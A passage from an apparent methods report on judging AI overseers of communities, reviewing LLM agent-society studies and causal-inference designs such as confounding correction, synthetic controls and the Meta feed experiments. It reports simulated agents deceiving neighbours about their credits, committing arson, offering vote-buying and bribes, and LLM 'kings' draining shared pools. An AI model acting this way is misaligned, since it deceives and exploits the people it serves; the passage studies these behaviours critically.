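The paper's explanation of why crime leveled off in the mixed town has a similar problem. Crime rose quickly at first, and the paper suggests that the later leveling off may reflect saturation or growing restraint. According to Emergence AI's website, crime leveled off when seven of the ten agents died. With only three agents left to commit crimes or be victims, crime could fall without any restraint.

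The counts need checking. The website lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent totals 237. That breakdown includes 28 acts of arson by Flora, while a narrative elsewhere in the paper describes 56. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns, but they could matter for finer comparisons.

### Checking the labels for deception

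Emergence AI could identify crimes from the tools agents used to commit them. Lying requires no particular tool, so the company had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag deception. The company then checked the flags against its records of credits, votes and other events.

| Town | Flags | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
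| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **81** | **39** | **11** | **14** | **17** |

On review, fewer than half the flagged cases were clear deception. In the declared experiments, Claude agents spread false claims as part of a planned test of how others would react, and the company left open whether these should count.

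The false flags matter for attribution because some towns had more of them than others. The classifier sometimes flagged an agent for truthfully reporting a theft or a fire, as if the agent had made it up. A town with more real crime has more true accusations, so the classifier has more chances to make this mistake. The Claude town had no crime and no false flags. An evaluator who compared raw flag counts would partly be comparing how often the classifier was wrong in each town.

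The Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions in the audit, the opposite of what its crime figures suggested. In most of them, an agent told neighbors that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when it still had some. But telling five neighbors counted as five deceptions, and all 29 Claude flags came from about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted much longer than the Grok town, and both averaged roughly one confirmed deception a day.

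The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but the company could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes across all the towns. Counting offers as completed deals would have greatly exaggerated the corruption.

The audit's counts are inconsistent. The paper attributes ten of the mixed town's 12 confirmed deceptions to Gemini agents, but also reports that all three flags against Grok agents were confirmed, which would bring the total to 13. The confirmed counts are also minimums, because the classifier could miss subtle lies and a few batches of actions failed to process.

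### Following the money

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) is more useful as a model of how to trace a failure. It simulates 100 agents living in Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents work and shop, and some own businesses, which can set prices and pay wages. The town has no government for an evaluator to judge, but the experiments show where money stops moving.

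The simulation records every payment. Money can enter or leave only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. At each of 41,328 hourly snapshots across 91 runs, the total in the system exactly matched the agents' balances. A second program recalculated each agent's change in wealth from that agent's transactions. So if wages don't rise when tourists spend more, a payment missing from the records is unlikely to be the reason.

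Regmi and colleagues first varied the number of tourists from 0.5 to 6 an hour, with eight or nine runs at each level. Tourist spending rose sharply, which confirmed that the change had affected the town. They then traced the effects of the change through the economy.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, in Nepalese rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
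| Businesses with any sales, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business with sales | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

More businesses made sales, and each earned more. Multiplying those two ratios gives the rise in revenue. This is true of any set of accounts, although the paper implies that it depends on conserving money. More importantly, wages barely moved (p = 0.42), so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Businesses changed the prices of only about 0.3% of their menu items, however many tourists came.

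The second experiment tested whether money would circulate if it did reach households. One day into the run, the program gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, they still had 96.7% of it. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend between 20% and 50% of such a windfall.

Randomizing within a run meant that both groups faced the same tourists, shops and prices. This design works well when the recipients spend little. If they had spent a lot, some of the money would have reached the other 80 agents, and the comparison would have missed part of the effect.

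The two experiments trace the failure to businesses not passing revenue on as wages and households not spending what they received, but they do not explain why either happened. Agents used the tool for setting prices only about 18 times in 28,000 tool calls, so the owners may never have considered it. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages and checking whether money then reaches workers, but they did not try this.

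Other comparisons tested changes to the town on matched seeds. Replacing the agents' model changed all eight measured outcomes, including a 22.9% drop in median wealth. Each change had p = 0.004, the lowest possible value with nine pairs. Some of this may reflect how well each model works with the software, because the replacement model needed several technical adjustments and its economic tools failed about twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but a comparison of only six pairs could have missed a moderate one.

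A different layout of the town served as a placebo. The paper describes its effects as null, but two of the eight outcomes each changed in a consistent direction across all six pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs. One of them, the failure rate of economic tools, fell by 15.5%. The layout may have mattered a little, though far less than the change of model.

The length of the run also affected conclusions about wealth mobility. After two weeks, only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, so the ranking looked almost fixed. After 12 weeks, 45% had moved. The 12-week figure comes from only four runs, but it suggests that a simulated society may not have settled after 15 days.

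Regmi and colleagues chose their seeds and hypotheses in advance and explain where they departed from the plan, most notably by running nine seeds per condition instead of 30. They also discarded one run because it had 56 tourist arrivals, just below the minimum of 56.5 they had set beforehand. Readers can judge that decision more easily than the choice of a representative run.

An evaluator of the invented reservoir town could keep the same kind of ledger for water. If a strict quota failed to keep water in the reservoir, the ledger would show whether households had used the water or stored it in tanks.

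### Studies in which one agent has power

*LLM Economist*, which has a tax planner, and de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulations of persuasion campaigns both place a single language model over a population. Other studies from 2026 use smaller groups, which makes it easier to change the overseer and the group separately.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison an evaluator needs. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by 60% before the program divides it equally. One agent is the manager and can spend tokens to punish or reward the others. In most of the experiments, all five agents ran on the same model, and groups with a Claude manager earned the most. That might have been because Claude managed well or because Claude agents were good workers.

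Seyedin and colleagues put each AI manager over four workers from a different model family. Qwen workers contributed at least one token in 91% to 95% of cases under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. They conclude that the workers' model determines cooperation, but they count any contribution as cooperation, and the amounts varied much more between managers. Qwen workers contributed an average of 19.0 tokens under Grok, 18.4 under Claude and 13.4 under GPT-4o. Claude workers contributed an average of 19.9 under Grok and 10.0 under Qwen.

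If these averages include the manager's own contribution, that contribution could directly change them by at most four tokens, a fifth of 20. The gap between Grok and Qwen managers is almost ten tokens, so the workers must have contributed differently too. No manager in these tests punished or rewarded anyone, so any influence must have come from messages, the manager's example or the possibility of punishment.

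Each pairing ran only twice, so an exact test could not give p below 0.33. The experiment also had no control group with four Qwen workers and one agent of another model without managerial powers, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from those powers and how much from having a different model in the group.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the ruler's powers. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original amount. In the reference game, all four have equal power. In two others, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is a "boss" who can take up to $30 in one game and a "king" who can take everything left in the other. In a fourth game, the king can also lie about the size of the pool.

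With GPT-5, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs when power was equal and in all five with a boss, but in none with a king. The difference between five surviving runs and none has p = 0.008, which is good evidence that an unlimited right to take from the pool was harmful with this model. With GPT-4o, the pool survived every run under both a boss and a king, but only three of five when the king could lie. With o4-mini, it survived only two of five runs even when power was equal, so at least some of those failures were not caused by a ruler.

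Borah reports that across 11 models, pools collapsed sooner when the ruler took a larger share of what was left, with a correlation of −0.86, and concludes from this that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens. The correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between games, because all four agents in a game run on the same model, and a model that makes a greedy king may also make greedy subjects. The ruler's average share can also be a poor guide to whether the pool survives. With GPT-5, the boss took 37.3% of the remaining pool on average and the pool survived, while the king took 37.5% and the pool collapsed in about four rounds.

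*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with no leader, a fixed leader and an elected leader, and found that elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6%. However, the groups with elections also included four candidates with assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups had only neutral voters, so the result reflects the whole arrangement rather than the election alone. Testing a group with the same four personalities and a randomly chosen leader would show how much the voting added.

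*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that sets taxes for simulated households. When it could try out candidate policies in an economic model first, simulated output was 10.29% higher during an epidemic and 8.89% higher without one than when it chose directly. The advantage was therefore not limited to the epidemic. The comparison measures the benefit of trying out policies first, but not whether the language model governs better than a simple tax rule. If the same economic model was used both to choose the policies and to score them, that would also explain part of the advantage.

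Other studies show how much an agent's behavior in power depends on its circumstances. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), agents can hand authority to a "center" and leave if it exploits them. Over ten matched episodes, two models were about equally willing to become centers, but one, Sol, started exploiting its members more often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes groups that write their own laws, including laws that exile members. How readily the agents sacrificed one another depended on how scarce fish were and on one sentence in the instructions.

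*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) concludes that a government's structure usually affects rule-breaking more than the choice of model does, except when very capable models face weak constraints. That ranking depends on which structures and models the researchers included. The study includes judgments of 28,112 transcript segments, but segments from the same run are not independent.

The table compares the four designs that bear most directly on attribution.

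| Study | What the researchers changed | Reference | Runs per condition | What the compared runs shared | Variation in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence AI | The model of all ten residents | Towns with other models | Several, with one reported | Starting conditions, weather and news schedules | None |
| Regmi and colleagues | Tourists, a cash grant, memory, layout or model | The baseline town | Mostly six to nine | Seeds | Demand and layout, on one map |
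| Seyedin and colleagues | The manager, over workers of another model | Other managers with the same workers | Two | Rules only | None |
| Borah | The ruler's powers | The same game with equal power | Five | Starting pool | None |

None of these four studies uses counterfactual replay. Borah's games would be an easy place to start, because their world has no random events and each agent's prompt contains only its instructions, the state of the pool and a short history. An evaluator could make copies of the round in which a king emptied the pool, let the king decide again in some, and force it to take a sustainable share in others.

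## Attribution when the society cannot be rerun

When a real city puts an AI model in charge of its water, nobody can restore the city to week 31 or rerun the year under the fixed rule. People also affect one another, so residents outside the overseer's control are a poor comparison for those under it. And because the overseer reacts to the conditions the evaluator is measuring, its strictest decisions tend to come when those conditions are worst.

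### An overseer that acts hardest in a crisis

Suppose a town has 200 weeks of records. Its overseer can ban garden watering for a week, and the bad outcome is a shortage, meaning a week in which some taps lose pressure.

| | Shortages in weeks with a ban | Shortages in weeks without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weeks | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Normal weeks | 1 of 10 (10%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
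| All weeks | 21 of 50 (42%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |

Someone who read only the bottom row would conclude that bans cause shortages. In fact, shortages were less common with a ban in both kinds of week. The bottom row is misleading because the overseer imposed 40 of its 50 bans in dry weeks, when shortages were likely anyway. Statisticians call this *confounding*. To correct for it, the evaluator compares like with like and weights each difference by how common that kind of week is:

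0.25 × (50 − 80) + 0.75 × (10 − 20) = −15 percentage points.

This correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the overseer's decisions and the risk of a shortage. If the overseer sometimes imposed a ban because a pump was failing, and nobody recorded the state of the pump, the corrected figure is still biased. The evaluator should also sort the weeks by conditions before each decision, since a ban changes the water level afterward. If the overseer had banned watering in every dry week, the records would contain no dry weeks without a ban for comparison.

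### Why randomizing individuals can miss the effect

Assigning policies at random removes confounding, but the evaluator has to choose what to randomize. Suppose the overseer sets quotas for 25 randomly chosen households in the reservoir town, and the fixed rule sets them for the other 25. All 50 households share one reservoir, so it runs dry for everyone or for no one. The two groups will have the same outcome even if the overseer's quotas drain the reservoir.

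Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes a local intervention, which changes one person's treatment, from a global one, which changes everyone's. Let Yᵢ(a, b) be person i's outcome when that person gets treatment a and everyone else gets b, with 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the old one. Averaged over all people, the two effects are

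local effect = Yᵢ(1, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0)

global effect = Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0).

The difference between them is Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(1, 0), the effect on a treated person of treating everyone else too. Statisticians call such effects *interference* or spillover.

Felton's example is a teenager who quits social media while friends keep using it. The friends still show the teenager posts, may pass on their anxiety, and may leave the teenager out by socializing mostly online. Institutions adapt as well. Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of major US newspapers and found that the online ones were more politically slanted. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved toward that of the print headlines. People who never use Facebook can read those headlines too, so an experiment that changed only some users' feeds would miss this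 effect.

Spillover can be larger than the direct effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that let Facebook users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Measuring only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that individual experiments on social media will usually underestimate effects on society, but note that feedback can also weaken or reverse an effect.

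### Designs for real communities

The most direct solution is to randomize whole communities, with some towns getting the overseer and others keeping their existing rules. This assumes that the towns don't affect one another, which would be false if they drew water from the same river. Each town is also only one observation, like each simulated run. Telling a 70% risk from a 30% risk would again take about 21 towns per policy, and few operators have 42 similar towns.

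A trial in Bradford, England, uses this design to study teenagers' social media use. Researchers assign whole school year groups either to carry on as usual or to use an app that limits social media, according to Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*. Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health* gives the size as about 4,000 pupils in 30 schools, and the full trial was due to start in autumn 2026. The trial can capture effects among classmates, but pupils may have friends in other year groups, and newspapers and app companies will not change their behavior because of one trial.

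An operator with only one city can switch the overseer on and off in randomly chosen periods, so that the switching does not follow the weather. This design works best when each period's effect ends with the period, but water saved in one week is still in the reservoir the next. Suppose each period with the overseer on improves the outcome by δ in that period and by 0.5δ in the next, and the operator strictly alternates between on and off. The measured difference is δ − 0.5δ = 0.5δ, but leaving the overseer on permanently would give 1.5δ, so the test finds a third of the true effect. Longer periods reduce this error but leave fewer periods to compare.

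In a *staged introduction*, communities get the system at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose a reservoir falls from 60% to 50% full in a town that has just received the overseer, and from 65% to 40% in a town that is still waiting. The estimated effect is

(50 − 60) − (40 − 65) = +15 percentage points.

This assumes that without the overseer, both reservoirs would have fallen by the same amount. The assumption may fail if officials send the overseer first to the towns in the most trouble. Choosing the order of the towns by lot prevents this.

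If only one town gets the overseer, the evaluator can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other towns. The evaluator chooses weights wⱼ so that the average closely matches the town's water level over the years before the overseer arrived. The effect at a later time t is then

Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ,

where Y₁ₜ is the level in the town with the overseer and Yⱼₜ is the level in town j. This assumes that the match would have continued and that nothing else important happened to only some of the towns. To judge whether the gap could be chance, the evaluator repeats the calculation for every other town as if it had received the overseer. With 19 other towns, the real one would have the largest gap by luck one time in 20, so p cannot be lower than 0.05.

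### The Facebook and Instagram feed experiments

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to test the algorithms that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues published the main results in 2023, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes them. From September 24 to December 23, consenting adults saw either the usual feed or a chronological one with the newest posts first.

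The chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. It had no significant effect on political polarization, knowledge of the news or voter turnout. A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

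Critics dispute what these results show about society as a whole. The experiment changed the feeds of individual participants, but their friends mostly kept the algorithmic feed and went on sharing what it showed them. Iyer notes that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the algorithm may also influence what people choose to write. This would affect the posts in both groups' feeds.

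Emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm may also have confounded the results. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 such changes during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of election fraud. The algorithmic feed used for comparison was therefore different from the usual one. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

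If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and affected only the algorithmic feed throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes were not in place for the whole experiment.

A more recent experiment suggests another reason for the lack of political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. For users previously on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval: 0.04 to 0.21).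 Switching it off had no detectable effect on the attitudes of users previously on the algorithmic feed, although this group was about three times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that users who switched it off kept following the same accounts. An algorithm's effects can therefore outlast it, which is also a problem for study designs that switch a system on and off. However, users had chosen their original feeds, so those who started with the algorithm may have differed from those who started without it in ways the researchers could not measure. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected partisanship or hostility toward the other party.

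The Meta experiments are good evidence that three months on a chronological feed did little to change a typical participant's politics in late 2020, but weak evidence about what years of algorithmic feeds had done to the country. The critics haven't measured that broader effect either, so its size remains unknown.

### Pricing software at German gas stations

Meta's researchers knew which feed each person had, but Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which German gas stations used the pricing software they studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The software became widely available in 2017, and stations had to report every price change to the government.

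Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain that they inferred adoption from sudden breaks in four kinds of behavior: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

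Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that makes adoption more likely but affects profits only through adoption. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that some head offices helped their stations pay for the software. Suppose a head office's support raises adoption by 40 percentage points and average margins by 6%. Adoption must then raise margins by 6%/0.4 = 15%.

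The study's actual estimate was also about 15%. It would be too high if the brands that promoted the software raised prices in other ways at the same time.

The effect was much stronger where stations had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all had adopted the software than when none had. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found no change in two-station markets when only one station adopted it. An experiment that gave the software to one station in each market could therefore have missed the effect. In markets where both had adopted, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting less profitable. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, so a short trial could also have missed the effect.

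The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figures. The earlier version used three kinds of behavior to identify adopters, and estimated that 30% of stations had adopted and that adoption raised margins by 9%. Later research suggests that the result may not apply to other markets. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment with an algorithm that colluded when it played against itself. When people could choose whether to use it, there was only limited evidence of collusion, partly because they overrode the algorithm and undercut its prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports evidence that prices might even be lower where algorithms both set prices and bid for advertising.

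Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software, which would show who uses it and whether competitors use the same program.

### What an operator should record

An operator can avoid much of this guesswork by keeping the right records from the start.

| Record | What it allows an evaluator to do |
|---|---|
| Each decision, its time and what the overseer knew | Compare decisions made under similar conditions |
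| The probability of each decision | Correct for the overseer's reactions to a crisis |
| The model version, its instructions and every manual override | Establish which policy was in force |
| Where and when the system was on, and why | Check whether it went first to places in trouble |
| Outcomes before it arrived and in places without it | Build a comparison group or synthetic control |

Emergency changes matter most because they come when outcomes are shifting fastest. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of Meta's 63 changes.

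The probabilities are useful even if nobody recorded the conditions. Suppose the overseer in the town with watering bans decided partly at random, imposing a ban with a probability of 80% in dry weeks and 1 in 15 in normal ones. The evaluator can weight each week by 1 divided by the probability of the decision the overseer made. The 20 shortages in dry weeks with a ban count as 1.25 each and the one in a normal week with a ban counts as 15, for a total of 40 in 200 weighted weeks, or 20%. The same calculation for weeks without a ban gives 35%, so the difference is again 15 points.

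This method requires some randomness, so an operator could let the overseer choose at random when two decisions seem about equally good. The method suits single decisions better than whole policies, because estimating the result of a different policy over a year requires the evaluator to multiply 52 weekly probabilities. If each were 80%, the product would be about 1 in 110,000, and a single recorded year could dominate the estimate.

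### When a simulation can replace a rerun

If there are no comparable towns and the overseer's decisions were not random, the evaluator may have to fit a simulation to the real town and rerun that instead. But *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that nobody can check a prediction about events that never happened.

The simulation should predict periods that the evaluator did not use to fit it. It should also reproduce the town's response to a real change, such as an earlier ban, because a model can match ordinary weeks without correctly predicting how people react to change. The alternative policy should be close to something the town has experienced.

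Suppose two simulations both match three years of records in which no household's quota fell below 80 liters a day, but in one of them households start hoarding if the quota falls below 60 liters. The simulations may give different results for whether a quota of 50 liters would have saved the reservoir, and the records can't show which is right. The evaluator should report the results from every simulation that passes the checks, including versions with reasonable design changes. The same applies to a probability of necessity calculated from simulated runs.

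Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked with a university's emergency team to simulate the evacuation of a graduation ceremony, using 13,000 language-model agents. This is one of the few simulations that officials have put to practical use. The team came to trust it after starting with scenarios they could check against reality. They used the results to train volunteers and plan evacuation procedures, not to forecast what would happen in an emergency. The study shows that a simulation can help people prepare, but not that people can use one to correctly assign blame for a past disaster.

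Luo and colleagues raise further objections to using simulated populations as evidence for policy. Language models may reproduce stereotypes of the groups they imitate, and the historical data available to check them may itself reflect discrimination. Once officials cite an uncertain result, later studies may treat it as an established fact. A simulation can also make a political choice, such as who should bear a water shortage, look like a technical one. An accurate model of how people react could also help a government manipulate them.

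Better data would reduce some of the errors, but a more accurate model would make manipulation easier and would not give residents a say in how it represents them. Luo and colleagues therefore want the people being simulated to help design and check the model, and to have a formal way to challenge its results. They also want a public record of who made each important choice, and independent validation. Independence is especially important for attribution, because an operator whose AI was overseeing a town during a disaster has an interest in a simulation showing that the disaster would have happened anyway.
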